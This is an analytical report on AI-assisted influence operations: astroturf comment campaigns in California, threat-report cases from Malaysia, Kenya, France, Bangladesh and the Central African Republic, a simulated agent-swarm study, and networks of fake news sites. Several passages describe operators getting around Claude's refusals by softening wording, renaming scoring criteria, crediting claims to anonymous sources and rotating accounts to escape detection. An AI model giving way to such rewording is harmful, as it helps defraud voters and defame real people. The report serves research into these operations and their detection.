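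Before the vote, the agency had received more than 20,000 emails against the rules. They came through CiviClick, a Washington company that sells software for advocacy campaigns. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, hired the company. Klink is also a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, which opposed the rules. He has not said who paid for the campaign. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said the company had contacted over half a million people from its own database of advocates. If no name was used twice, about 4% of the people contacted had an email sent in their name.

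The Los Angeles Times exposed the campaign in February 2026, and Government Technology also ran the report, under the headline *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. It is not clear that AI generated the comments or that they swayed the board. Whether the people named on the letters had agreed to send them is a separate question.

The main evidence that AI wrote the letters is CiviClick's own advertising. The company has called itself "the first and best AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform", and its website offers AI help with writing individual letters instead of a repeated form letter. Clevinger confirmed to Takemura that clients can use AI to personalise messages, but denied that the company had used it in this campaign. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, does not believe him. No published evidence settles the question.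 The text of the letters may not settle it either, because software without AI can also vary a letter by swapping phrases, as the FCC campaigns did.

There is better evidence on consent, though still very little. Agency staff wrote to 172 people whose names were on comments. Only five answered. Two confirmed that they had sent a letter, and three said they knew nothing about it. Taken at face value, the replies show only that at least three of the 172 did not knowingly send a letter and at least two did, so the share of forgeries in that group could be anywhere from 2% to 99%. Some who said they knew nothing may have forgotten clicking a button, and others who had never heard of the campaign may have ignored the agency's message as spam. A Sierra Club campaigner separately reached four people, who all said they had not sent anything. CiviClick denies sending any email without consent.

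Staff also noticed that one email thanked the agency's executive officer, Wayne Nastri, for opposing a rule that his own agency had written. They saw that several messages came from a single CiviClick address but appeared to be from different people. The platform may deliver its users' mail this way, so the shared address is weaker evidence of forgery than the three denials.

Whether AI wrote a letter is a separate question from whether the named sender consented to it. A lobbyist who types a letter by hand and sends it in a stranger's name has forged it, while a resident can have a model draft a letter, read it and send it without deceiving anyone.

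As for the vote, agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced it, and Klink said in a magazine article that the platform "made the ultimate difference". Klink's claim appeared in a sponsored article and is worth little as evidence, because he and CiviClick both profit from a reputation for winning. The insiders had no such motive, but they were describing the decisions of board members who had many other reasons to vote no:

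- Southern California Gas and its allies had spread misleading claims about the rules and encouraged mayors and other officials to write letters, testify and pass resolutions. Klink counts almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups among the opponents.
- Bill Essayli, the US Attorney in Los Angeles, had warned the board that his office would challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances in court. Such a challenge was a real prospect, since a federal appeals court had struck down Berkeley's ban on gas in new buildings in 2023.
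- About 250 people joined the board's meeting in person or online. Many of the opponents worried about the cost of refitting their homes and the strain on the power grid.

The result would have been reversed if two members had voted the other way, so the emails could have decided it by persuading only two members, or they could have made no difference. It is impossible to tell which without knowing how each member would have voted if the emails had not been sent. The agency's spokeswoman could not say whether the campaign had influenced the members.

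### The Bay Area and North Carolina

The evidence of forgery is stronger for a smaller campaign in the San Francisco Bay Area. The Common Sense Coalition, organised by the business association the Bay Area Council, used a platform called Speak4 to email board members of the regional air district about pollution rules. Sierra Club (2026), citing the San Francisco Chronicle, reports that the campaign sent dozens of emails. *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign*, a Sierra Club press release carried by CleanTechnica, says the newspaper confirmed that at least ten were sent in the names of people who had not consented. That is a large share of the emails, whereas the denials in Los Angeles concern a handful of letters out of 20,000. Speak4 also advertises its use of AI, but nobody has shown that AI wrote these emails either.

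In North Carolina, CiviClick sent emails in favour of a gas pipeline. Two county commissioners replied to emails they thought were from constituents, and the people they reached did not know what the commissioners were talking about. A reply counted as a success for the letter in the Cornell experiment, but these replies exposed the campaign because the emails carried the names of real people whom the commissioners could ask.

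Organised letter-writing is a normal part of politics, and supporters of such rules do it too. Earthjustice's *Tell Bay Area air regulators to protect home appliance rules* invites readers to use its website to send the air district a letter. Many of these letters will probably resemble one another. They differ from the disputed emails because the people named on them choose to send them, but a regulator cannot tell that from the text.

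### Checking who sent a comment

The companies' records would show much of this, including who clicked what and whether a model drafted the letters. In March 2026, 22 state and local officials asked California's attorney general and four district attorneys to investigate both Californian campaigns. No formal investigation had begun when Takemura reported on the case that month. The FCC case suggests that an investigation could take years but produce useful evidence. New York's attorney general did not publish findings on the 2017 comments until May 2021, but obtained internal documents that revealed the industry's plan and what it paid.

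Nastri told his board in March that staff were considering a "more aggressive" check of the existing comments and, in the longer term, a secure portal for new ones. By June, some agencies that handle energy projects and environmental rules were considering systems to screen out comments that AI may have written, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026).

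Screening the text is the least promising of these. In 2023 Kreps and Kriner cited detectors with an accuracy of close to 90%. If a detector wrongly flags one genuine comment in ten, an agency that receives 1,000 genuine comments will discard 100 of them. It will also flag comments from residents who had a model help them write, including people who are unsure of their English, and miss forgeries written by people. The regulator needs to know whether the named person consented to the comment, and a detector does not test for that.

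Weiss recommended CAPTCHAs, the small puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. A genuine commenter can solve one in a few seconds, though someone with poor eyesight needs longer. CAPTCHAs rely on being easy for people and hard for computers, which is much less true now that AI models can interpret images. They also don't stop a company from collecting comments elsewhere and delivering them by email.

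A portal could instead send each commenter a message and count the comment only once they confirm it. This checks consent directly if the address belongs to the person named, but some genuine commenters will never confirm. When South Coast staff contacted 172 people, only two confirmed their letters, so a strict rule would have removed 170 comments without anyone knowing how many were real. An immediate confirmation link would surely get more confirmations than a later enquiry from a stranger. Requiring an identity document would stop more forgeries, but it would also exclude people without one and end anonymous comments, which some federal agencies accept.

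Officials can also give less weight to the number of messages they receive. Kreps and Kriner suggest that legislators rely more on district polls and town meetings, where they can see who is speaking. But polls cost money, and meetings favour people with spare time and strong feelings. This approach also reduces the influence of a resident who writes one sincere email that makes no new argument, even in a district where nobody forges letters.

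People may then stop writing to officials. *The Second Order Effects of LLMs and Generative AI on Political Communication* (Schiff, Schiff and Dietrich, 2025) sets out a study of whether knowing that AI might have written letters to officials changes how people think about taking part in politics. If it does, a campaign could weaken this channel for everyone even if it persuaded no officials.

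## Fake accounts aimed at every constituency in Malaysia

In September 2026 Anthropic described a service that offered clients social media accounts, text and a choice of targets in one package. Anthropic banned the Claude account behind the service, labelled the case GTG-84005 internally, and linked it to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology firm in Istanbul. The firm denies any involvement.

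The service mainly targeted Malaysia, where a general election is approaching. The operator passed it off as a tool for cyber defence and countering disinformation, but advertised it in documentation as a "military-grade, AI-driven, real-time political operations ecosystem".

### From voter records to artificial views

Malaysians elect one member of parliament in each of 222 constituencies, so a thousand extra votes help a party more in a close seat than in a safe one. The operator collected census and electoral data, including millions of voter records, and used Claude to build a system that profiled voters in all 222 constituencies. Its themes were race, religion and royalty, the most sensitive subjects in Malaysian politics. The country has a Malay Muslim majority, large Chinese and Indian minorities, and nine hereditary rulers who take turns as king.

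The published evidence shows that the operator could pick out the voters of one constituency, but not that those voters saw different messages from voters elsewhere. A thousand accounts spread evenly over Malaysia's 222 constituencies would leave four or five for each, and people anywhere can read a post on X.

The operator ran about 1,000 fake accounts on X. New accounts behaved like ordinary users for a while before joining a campaign. The operator managed the accounts through dashboards built with Claude Code, a version of Claude that writes and runs software. The dashboards tracked the likes and views each target received, and one setting fixed the total number of artificial views a target should get. A request in support of the prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, was for a million views on his account, or about 1,000 from each fake account.

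The operator's own dashboard recorded millions of views for one senior government official. Anthropic could not verify these numbers, and a firm that charges for views has a reason to exaggerate them. Even accurate numbers would not show how many people saw the posts, because fake accounts can generate views. Fake views might still make a politician look popular to real users who notice the count, but nobody has measured this effect.

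The operator also had a news site, Malaysia Pulse, whose domain dates from 10 May 2026. Software copied articles from real Malaysian outlets, and Claude rewrote them several times before the site published them under invented reporters' names. The site also republished articles from foreign state media, such as China's Xinhua and Russia's Sputnik, without crediting them. A linked YouTube channel posted a single video. The site and channel were small compared with the commercial network of news sites described in the next section.

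The last component was a set of fabricated intelligence dossiers that made allegations against an opposition politician and civil-society organisations. According to Anthropic, the operator had invented the allegations. When Claude searched for evidence to support allegations against named people, it found none.

### Refusals and the Category Two rating

Claude refused some requests and only partly complied with others. It identified one dossier as material for political defamation, and it objected to wording that openly described a psychological operation. The operator negotiated milder wording and kept working towards the same capability.

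This was possible because most of the parts have ordinary uses. Political parties keep databases of voters by constituency, marketing firms track likes and views, and newsrooms rewrite agency copy. A single request for one of these parts, worded neutrally, gives a model little reason to refuse. The purpose is much easier to see from an account's whole history, and Anthropic's monitoring of accounts ended the operator's access. But the ban could not remove the software that Claude had already written.

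Anthropic rated the case Category Two on the Breakout Scale. The operator had placed material on several platforms, which rules out Category One, but Anthropic found no sign that it had spread to genuine communities. Millions of artificial views would not count as a breakout. The scale is less suited to the dossiers, because a dossier could harm its subject if a single editor or party leader believed it, even if it never appeared in public.

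### Who was the customer?

Anthropic did not name a customer, and the clues are ambiguous. The request for views supported the prime minister and the dossiers attacked an opposition politician, as a pro-government client might want. But the operator was also trying to win a contract from the Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission (MCMC), the communications regulator, and could have picked the same targets for a demonstration. Either explanation could be true without the prime minister or his office having known about the operation. Anthropic found no evidence that the operator won the contract.

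The regulator denied involvement the day after Anthropic published. It said in a statement, quoted in Haizan's *Laporan Anthropic* (2026), that such work was not part of its functions or mandate. BBS posted a denial on LinkedIn the same day. Malaysiakini's *Istanbul tech firm rejects claims it abused Claude AI* (2026) reports that the firm denied any "involvement, knowledge, or approval". The firm said it was reviewing whether someone, possibly a person previously associated with it, had used its name or digital assets without its knowledge, and it promised to file a criminal complaint once it had concrete findings. Anthropic writes of "clear links" to the firm but does not explain them in detail, so it is hard for outsiders to judge which account is right.

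Neow Choo Seong, communications director of the political coalition Barisan Nasional, asked why a private company had found the operation before the Malaysian authorities did. He called for a joint investigation by the regulator, the police and the agency CyberSecurity Malaysia, as reported in The Straits Times' *AI influence operation targeting voters a threat to Malaysia, says MCA* (2026).

The official inquiry has since depended on the same private company. On 17 November the communications ministry told parliament in writing that the regulator was asking Anthropic for details that might identify those responsible, as Vila Camino reported in *Malasia pide explicaciones a Anthropic por el presunto uso de su IA* (2026). It added that the government was drafting a law on AI governance. The Star's *MCMC seeks details from Anthropic over alleged AI use in political manipulation* (2026) calls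 the operation "foreign-linked". That description fits a firm in Istanbul, but the firm's client could still have been Malaysian.

Six days later the deputy minister, Teo Nie Ching, told MPs that the regulator had made no further progress because it was still waiting for Anthropic's response (Morden, 2026, *No progress in AI political influence probe as MCMC awaits Anthropic response*). One MP complained that Teo had given the same answer on 11 November. Anthropic wrote in September that it shared intelligence with authorities "where appropriate", but did not name any in Malaysia.

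### Other networks of fake accounts

The Malaysia operation used the model mostly for software engineering. A Kenyan operator in the same report used Claude to write posts. The operator supplied a topic, talking points and hashtags, and asked for batches of exactly 50 posts that would look like spontaneous comments from ordinary people. At 12.5 posts an hour, the rate in the earlier worked example, a person would need four hours to write one batch.

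Many of the posts praised Kenya's energy minister, Opiyo Wandayi, for stopping a rise in electricity prices. Others claimed that the opposition coalition was breaking up ahead of the 2027 election. The operator used the same process to advertise retail brands, in one case with a link in every fifth post. Anthropic found no evidence of government involvement and rated the campaign Category One. It also concluded that the posts reached no real people. That seems too strong, since the network it describes includes local influencers, who presumably have some real followers.

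OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two groups of ChatGPT users, both probably in China, who also wanted short posts in bulk. The first group probably worked on the social media team of a private Chinese company that had provincial governments as clients. They posed as Americans on X and blamed AI data centres for rising electricity bills, posting comments and images from ChatGPT alongside links to genuine news stories. They also posed as Chinese immigrants and wrote to a YouTuber, a former Chinese police officer living in the US, to encourage him to criticise American policy. ChatGPT refused their requests for personal attacks on the dissident Li Ying.

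The second group criticised US tariffs and technology policy in English, Italian, Japanese and Chinese. Its members asked for cartoons that showed President Trump but never China's leader, Xi Jinping. One of them called the accounts a "water army", a common Chinese term for accounts that flood a platform with comments.

Both groups also used ChatGPT for office work. The first asked it for code to automate logins and had it polish reports on how to build believable Facebook personas and keep backup accounts in case the platform removed the originals. Most of the posts OpenAI identified drew little or no engagement. OpenAI rated the tariff campaign Category One and found no meaningful breakout from the data centre campaign either.

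OpenAI has a stake in this case because it depends on data centres and because accounts connected to the tariff campaign had spread false claims that ChatGPT users' data had leaked. Its evidence shows that covert operators joined an argument Americans were already having, but gives no reason to think that China caused people's worries about their electricity bills.

The influence-for-hire service that Anthropic described in its first threat report, in March 2025, gave Claude more control over the accounts. Claude wrote for 100 or more personas and decided when each should comment on or like other people's posts. In Kenya, by contrast, Claude sometimes delivered the posts with a button for copying them all, and somebody still had to publish them. By joining other people's conversations, a persona can reach people who would never have looked for its posts. The 2025 personas engaged with tens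 of thousands of genuine accounts, although none of their posts went viral.

### What coordinated agents would add

A further step would be to let agents run the campaign together. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes AI swarms, groups of AI agents that keep stable identities over time and work towards a shared goal. It draws on *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, a *Science* article published earlier that year by 22 researchers, three of whom also worked on *IO Factory*.

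Each agent in a swarm has its own memory and account. The agents can write in different voices and enter a conversation at different times while pushing the same story, so investigators lose the clues that identical text and simultaneous posting provide. If a line of argument draws no replies, a swarm can try another within the hour, whereas the Kenyan operator would have had to notice the failure and order a new batch.

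Swarms could also make an opinion look widely shared. Someone who sees the same opinion from a dozen seemingly unconnected people over several weeks may conclude that most people hold it, even if no single post was persuasive. Investigators would have to study how whole groups of accounts behave over time to expose this, but platforms restrict access to the necessary data.

Parts of this already exist in the 2025 service and in the agent-run campaigns that the New York Times reported on, but there is no public evidence yet that a swarm has changed opinion in a real electorate.

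### The IO Factory simulation

Olejnik and colleagues built a simulated social network with accounts, followers, posts and feeds, because releasing a swarm on real voters would be unethical. In August 2026 they published results from runs with 10,000 simulated citizens, each with a persona and a score from 0 to 10 for every opinion under study. A campaign run added 1,000 operator agents with their own accounts, and a manager agent that read progress summaries and sent the operators private instructions. Google's Gemma 4 31B selected the agents' actions and wrote their posts.

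Each campaign had ten phases, including studying the population, spreading material, adjusting the approach and evaluating the outcome. One campaign tried to increase both trust in Russia and support for eating insects. Another tried to lower trust in public institutions. The researchers ran each campaign 13 times and paired every run with a baseline run that had the same citizens but no operators or manager.

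A post could affect a citizen only if it appeared in that citizen's view and the system recorded an exposure. A language model then judged the post's relevance, its persuasiveness, which way it pointed and how confident the judgement was. A fixed formula turned this into a change in the citizen's score:

change = persuasiveness × trust in the source × the citizen's own weight × repetition × update rate × direction × confidence

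The direction is negative if the post points towards a lower score. The repetition factor can shrink each time a citizen sees the post again. Scores always stay between 0 and 10.

The main result is the directional lift, which is how much further citizens' average score moved towards the campaign's goal than it did in the baseline run:

lift = *q* × [(campaign end − campaign start) − (baseline end − baseline start)]

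*q* is 1 if the campaign's goal is to raise the score and −1 if the goal is to lower it. Suppose average trust in public institutions starts at 5.0 and falls to 4.5 with operators present, but only to 4.8 without them. The campaign accounts for 0.3 of the 0.5-point fall, so the lift is 0.3.

| Goal of the campaign | Directional lift, on a scale of 0 to 10 | Exposures that changed a score | Citizens' posts on the topic at the end |
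|---|---|---|---|
| More support for eating insects | 0.132 | 29.3% | 1.0% |
| More trust in Russia | 0.130 | 33.5% | 2.9% |
| Less trust in public institutions | 0.336 | 90.4% | 42.6% |

All three lifts are statistically significant, though small on a ten-point scale. About half the citizens interacted with an operator. The effect on public institutions was larger, but that campaign had one goal instead of two and used a different scenario, so the result does not show that trust is easier to destroy than to build. Citizens posted almost three times as much about Russia as about eating insects, yet the lifts were nearly equal, so even in the simulation, how much people talked about a subject was a poor guide to how far their opinions moved.

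### Why simulated citizens are weak evidence

The size of these effects depends on numbers that the researchers chose. If they doubled the update rate, each exposure would move a citizen's score twice as far, and the lift would roughly double even if the campaign stayed the same. Statistical significance shows only that the simulator produces similar results each time it runs. More runs would make the estimate more precise but would not add evidence about real people.

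Another weakness is that Gemma rated the persuasiveness of posts it had written itself, and the researchers had not yet calibrated its ratings against human ones. A post that a model rates highly may bore real readers, who can scroll past it or ask a friend about it. The researchers also found signs that the content of a campaign varies with the model that runs it.

The simulated campaign also had far more accounts relative to its audience than the Malaysian one, with one operator account for every ten citizens. To match that ratio among a million X users, the Malaysian operator would have needed 100,000 fake accounts instead of 1,000. Olejnik and colleagues left platform moderation for future work, so the results do not show how a campaign would fare if a platform kept suspending its accounts.

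They say their results do not estimate real-world persuasion. The simulator is better suited to comparing assumptions, since a researcher can keep a campaign fixed, change how the feed selects posts, and trace where the outcome starts to differ. They also ran it with 100,000 simulated citizens and 10,000 operators to show that it works at that size. It would need to reproduce the results of experiments on people before anyone used it to forecast the effect of a real campaign.

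## Seventy fake news sites run by an advertising agency

Another network in the same September 2026 report consisted mainly of about 70 news sites, whereas in the Malaysian operation the news site Malaysia Pulse was secondary to the fake accounts. Anthropic labelled the news-site network GTG-54002 and traced it to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France.

The sites posed as independent local newsrooms. They published at least 8,913 articles under the names of invented journalists, in about 20 languages, for readers on six continents. Each site had a matching account on X, and more than 250 other X accounts, many with AI-generated profile photos, posted comments to promote the articles. One person writing an article an hour, the rate in the earlier example, would have needed more than four years of 40-hour weeks to write them all.

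### From a real story to a slanted one

For much of the material, the operator's software took an article from a legitimate outlet and had Claude rewrite it for a chosen country and political slant. Claude also wrote some articles from scratch. Every request specified the same layout, with fixed lengths and web formatting, so the software could publish the result automatically.

Each article also contained three or four links to other pages on its site. Search engines rank pages partly by the links to them, and the operator designed the articles to raise the sites' rankings. A site that ranks well can attract readers who have never seen its X account.

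Anthropic found three recurring kinds of manipulation, illustrated here with invented examples:

- Opposite slants on one story. A government raises the tax on diesel. On one site the story is about ministers finally tackling air pollution, and on another it is about ministers punishing drivers.
- Politics added to a neutral story. A bridge closes for repairs, and the rewritten report blames the governing party for years of neglect.
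- Stories moved across borders without their context. A report on a hospital strike in Brazil appears on a site for readers in another region. It leaves out the local pay dispute, so the strike looks like a sign that public hospitals are failing everywhere.

None of these requires a false fact, so a fact-checker has little to correct. In the first example, the tax on diesel did go up. One agency can also work for clients who disagree with each other by rewriting articles in opposite directions. Nobody has measured whether this tailoring made the articles more persuasive.

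### Filler and payload

The 8,913 articles average about 127 per site. Of these, 318 (3.6%) were about the Democratic Republic of Congo. They generally supported the Congolese government's position on regional mineral deals and on its tensions with neighbouring Rwanda.

The DRC articles may have been the material somebody wanted to spread, with most of the rest as filler. A site with 127 articles on many subjects looks more like a newspaper and less like a campaign than one that covers only Congolese minerals, and it gives search engines more to list. The network's followers on X fit this explanation. In the first few weeks, most of the fake personas that followed its accounts had ties to the DRC, and the account for its DRC news page was the most popular. Because many of those followers were fake, the account's popularity is better evidence of where somebody was putting in effort than of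 what real readers wanted.

The operator also concentrated on the United States, Brazil and France, and slanted articles for readers there, so the other 96.4% was not all harmless padding. Some of these articles may have been meant for other clients, or as samples to show prospective ones, but counting articles by subject can't establish that. The remaining 3.6% was still 318 articles, two and a half times the average site's entire output.

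The sites probably had at least four months to find readers, which is longer than Anthropic suggests when it says it disrupted the operation before it could build an authentic audience. The operator registered the domains in mid-2025, and the report covers activity that Anthropic stopped from December 2025 onwards. Even so, a new site can need more than four months to rank well in search results. Most of the articles Anthropic identified drew little visible engagement. It found no spread beyond the network's own sites and accounts, so it rated the network Category Two on the Breakout Scale.

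### How the network came to light

On 11 September 2025, sites in the network published almost identical articles about the conflict between the DRC and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. Independent newsrooms don't normally publish such similar articles at almost the same time. The tone varied to suit each region, and many X accounts shared the links in a coordinated way.

The technical evidence was stronger. The operator had registered all the domains from France within ten weeks and ran the sites from what was in effect one installation of the publishing software on shared hosting. Running the sites together saved work, but the installation had an identifier that tied them all to one account. Investigators could therefore start from one site and connect about 70 outlets that looked unrelated. The X accounts that posted comments were created in the same period as the sites, mostly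 in June and July 2025.

The model's articles were still similar enough to be matched with one another, although the 2023 forecast was that copypasta would disappear as a clue. The clues from hosting and timing did not depend on the wording. Such clues are becoming more important, because AI-written text is now too common to be suspicious in itself. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) describes a study in which the search-marketing company Graphite ran AI detectors on samples of English-language articles. In early 2026 the detectors classed about half of them as AI-generated.

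The agency's clients remain unknown. The network took different political sides, apparently depending on who was paying, so Anthropic concluded that the agency was selling influence as a service. Anthropic saw signs that one or more customers had a stake in the conflict between the DRC and Rwanda, but it could not confirm who had commissioned the articles and found no evidence that any government had directed them. PressAfrik's *L'IA d'Anthropic Claude a été utilisée pour des opérations d'influence*, which carries a report by the French broadcaster RFI, does not identify the clients either. Articles supporting a government's position could come from that government, from a company with an interest in the mineral deals, or from supporters acting on their own.

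### Fabricated news in batches

An operator in Gaibandha District, in northern Bangladesh, used software that prompted Claude to write entirely fabricated news in Bengali. Each batch consisted of 15 headlines, three detailed stories and 15 descriptions for an image generator. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines, 300 stories and 1,500 image descriptions. The operator rotated through 29 Claude accounts to avoid usage limits and detection.

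The operator targeted rural supporters of the Awami League, which lost power in Bangladesh's 2024 uprising, particularly those with limited literacy. The operator therefore converted the text into audio and video for livestreams on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok. There were as many image descriptions as headlines, presumably so each headline could have its own picture. The operator wanted the stories to be "hot and aggressive" and simple, "so even village people understand", and wrote that "no one knows the news is fake". The stories smeared the party's opponents, including the Bangladesh Nationalist Party and leaders of the student protests, as foreign agents or as people who would bring in Taliban-style rule.

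A second program could schedule videos on YouTube a month ahead. Invented scandals can be prepared that early because they don't go out of date the way reports of real events do. Unlike the LKM network, which needed a supply of other people's journalism, the Bangladeshi operator needed only to know which opponents to make up stories about.

The viewers already supported the party, so the stories were more likely to anger or mobilise them than to convert them. It is not known whether they did either. Anthropic rated the operation Category Three because it found matching videos on several Bangladesh-focused channels across the three platforms. But it could not identify the channels that published the entire output, and it found no sign of a wider audience. If the operator ran the channels with the matching videos, Category Two would fit better, since the videos would not have spread to anyone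 else's channels. Anthropic found no proof that the Awami League had directed or paid for the work.

### Newsrooms that already have an audience

A Russian speaker in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, used Claude to produce daily material for Radio Lengo Songo, a station on 98.9 FM that already had an audience. The material favoured Russia and the country's government and attacked France and the opposition. The Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, created and funded the station in 2017, according to the project All Eyes on Wagner. Anthropic linked the Russian speaker to Politology, Wagner's influence branch, which Russia's foreign intelligence service is thought to have taken over in late 2023.

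The operator supplied the topics and talking points, and Claude turned them into scripts, graphics and posts that looked like a local journalist's work. The operator also offered places on a Russian training programme for foreign journalists in return for airtime on the national broadcaster. Listeners could then hear Russian state material as part of the broadcaster's ordinary programming.

Claude also did management work for the station. It drafted job descriptions, a three-strike dismissal process, and employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent". The operator scored employees' articles against criteria and asked Claude which employees to keep. When Claude objected that the criteria gave weight to politics, the operator gave them neutral names and kept scoring. Claude refused to name real people as militants, an accusation that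 could have led the security forces to act against them. The operator then attributed such claims to anonymous sources.

The operation reached Category Four, the level for mainstream media. The main evidence for that rating is that other local news outlets carried the material. Being on the radio would not justify the rating by itself, because the station was the operation's own outlet. There is no published figure for how many people heard the material or what they thought of it.

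Anthropic also removed four accounts whose users supplied material to established Russian state outlets, including Sputnik, RIA Novosti and RT. One user, a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, turned Romanian and Moldovan news, polls and opposition posts into articles in Russian. Sputnik Moldova's Telegram channel and RIA Novosti published the articles, and a network of other outlets repeated them, so that a single story seemed to be confirmed by several independent sources. The same user also spread fabricated claims about Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, before the September 2025 parliamentary election.

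Another user, a contractor, took material from Telegram channels and had Claude write it up in Latin American Spanish. The results went to Sputnik's Spanish service and to a supposedly independent Telegram channel that presented pro-Kremlin stories as local commentary. In one of the Russian state-media cases, Claude marked claims as unverified, and the user told it to remove the warnings.

| Operation | How it reached people | Breakout category | Known reach |
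|---|---|---|---|
| LKM network | About 70 new sites and more than 300 X accounts | Two | Little visible engagement with most articles |
| Bangladeshi operator | Livestreams and scheduled videos | Three | Matching videos on several channels, with no sign of a wider audience |
| Radio Lengo Songo | FM radio, Telegram and local news outlets | Four | Daily broadcasts, audience unmeasured |
| Russian state-media desks | Telegram, websites and television | None given | From about 2,000 views of one Telegram post to text read on air |

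It is hard to say how much AI added to the state outlets' influence, because they already had editors and an audience. The model mainly let each employee produce more. Anthropic could not tell what share of the outlets' output had passed through Claude. The only precise view count for a matched post, about 2,000 on Telegram, is small for a state news service.

### Sites built for advertising and sites built for influence

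Most owners of AI-written news sites probably want advertising money. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, calls such sites AI content farms. Its published total rose from 49 in its first count, in May 2023, to 3,749 by September 2026. According to Misbar's *Concerns rise as AI generated news websites proliferate online* (2023), NewsGuard found the first 49 by searching for chatbot error messages, so it would have missed any site whose owner deleted them.

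NewsGuard now uses detection software and has analysts check the results. The tracker by Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues, *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, includes a site only if it meets four conditions:

- AI produces a substantial part of the content.
- Nobody exercises significant oversight before publication.
- An average reader could assume that people wrote the articles.
- The site does not clearly disclose its use of AI.

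The oversight condition would exclude the Russian state-media desks, where professional editors were in charge. The total therefore covers only one kind of automated site, not all news written with AI's help.

NewsGuard's count also misses many sites. *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* (Jordaan, 2026) reports on an investigator who has identified more than 15,000 in French alone, four times NewsGuard's total for all languages. In March, NewsGuard (2026) counted 3,006 sites and said the total was growing by 300 to 500 a month. At that pace it would have passed 4,500 by September, so either growth slowed or the published total lags behind.

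Starting such a site costs little. NewsGuard's *Watch Out*, from around the 2024 US election, mentions an analyst who set one up for $100. At that price, 70 sites would cost $7,000. The sites usually earn money from programmatic advertising, in which software places ads on pages automatically, often without regard to the pages' quality. *AI slop websites rise fivefold with GEO optimization* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026) reports that monthly requests for ads from such pages rose from 184 million in January 2026 to 834 million in September. (GEO, or generative engine optimisation, means writing pages so that AI systems will recommend them.) Requests measure advertising activity, so they can rise faster than the number of sites.

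An owner can also get an audience by buying legitimate news sites. Brown Brothers Media did this and filled the sites with AI text, plagiarised material and invented writers, according to *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire* (Dupré and Christian, 2026). The company said it got 50 million page views a month. It stopped publishing, at least for a time, after Dupré and Christian's investigation, they reported in *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* (2026).

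Both kinds of site therefore use fake bylines and rewritten articles, but they are funded differently. A site that depends on advertising needs visitors and can publish whatever attracts them, whereas an influence site can do without visitors as long as a client or government covers its costs. Output may also help tell them apart. NewsGuard says content farms tend to publish dozens of articles a day, while the LKM sites averaged about one a day at most if they ran for four months. That slow pace and the political slant fit a business with paying clients better than one that depends on ad revenue.

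An influence operation can also use a false story that somebody else invented. An AI content farm called CitizenWatchReport claimed that two US senators had spent $814,000 on hotels in Ukraine. Russian state media repeated the claim, which then spread to large American social media accounts. NewsGuard does not say why the site published the claim.

NewsGuard does not fully break down its total by motive. By March 2026 it had linked 358 of the 3,006 sites, or 12%, to Storm-1516, a pro-Russian operation whose sites imitate local newspapers. The share built for influence must be at least that high, since other operators run such sites too.

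## CopyCop and Storm-1516: Russian fake local news sites

Storm-1516 is Microsoft's name for a Russian operation that invents scandals about politicians, usually with forged documents or videos of supposed witnesses. Many of the stories appear on CopyCop, a network of fake news sites. In a May 2025 report, VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, identified the man behind the sites as John Mark Dougan, a former American police officer who moved to Russia in 2016.

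### From one site to several hundred

Dougan began registering websites from Russia in 2017. Some sold computer equipment or promoted his book, and others attacked people who had investigated him. He later added a few fake news sites, including DCWeekly, which posed as an American outlet with its own reporters. The BBC and Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub exposed DCWeekly in December 2023.

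From January 2024, Dougan registered dozens more sites that posed as newspapers in cities such as Chicago, Miami and London. When the New York Times wrote about the American ones, he replied that he owned them but denied they were part of a Russian operation, according to Recorded Future (2024). That May, the network gained 120 sites in three days, and Recorded Future found more than 1,000 invented journalists on them.

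By March 2025 VIGINUM had linked 293 sites to the network, including some that were no longer active. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) counted more than 300 new sites between January and September of that year, mostly for French, German and American readers. A few published in Turkish, Ukrainian or Swahili. The two counts almost certainly overlap, so the known total is between 300 and 600. Far fewer may still be online. The 84 French sites whose articles Icard, Vuichard and colleagues studied in *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) have all since shut down.

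The evidence ties the operation to the Russian state, but the chain of command is less clear. The US Treasury imposed sanctions on a Moscow think tank, the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, for directing and subsidising deepfakes about candidates in the 2024 election, according to DFRLab's *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026). VIGINUM confirmed Dougan's role but not the think tank's. Ukrainian intelligence says a GRU unit paid for the servers and AI tools, according to Meduza's summary of a Bloomberg investigation, *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026).

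### Why a site poses as a local paper

Few people can tell whether a small newspaper in another state exists, whereas anyone can check whether the BBC has run a story. Some CopyCop sites took the names of defunct local papers, so a reader who searched for the name might find traces of the original paper.

CopyCop's sites mix their fabrications with filler, as the LKM network may have done. The operators use a language model to rewrite articles from real outlets, including entertainment and technology news. Of 35 American sites that Recorded Future examined in 2025, only six had carried the network's own fabrications or appeared on social media. The other 29 only republished rewritten news, but the operators could use any of them to plant a story later.

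The routine articles make the site look like a working newspaper to someone who follows a link to the fabricated story, so they can serve their purpose with hardly any readers. In June 2024 Recorded Future found that social media users were sharing little or none of the network's new AI-generated text.

*How France learned to fight Russian disinformation* describes a fake story that linked President Emmanuel Macron to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The operators published it under the name and photo of a real journalist. They had also prepared 91 other fake articles in his name, which gave him a false history as a reporter. The story had more than a million views by the time the site went down later that day.

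### From a throwaway account to a US senator

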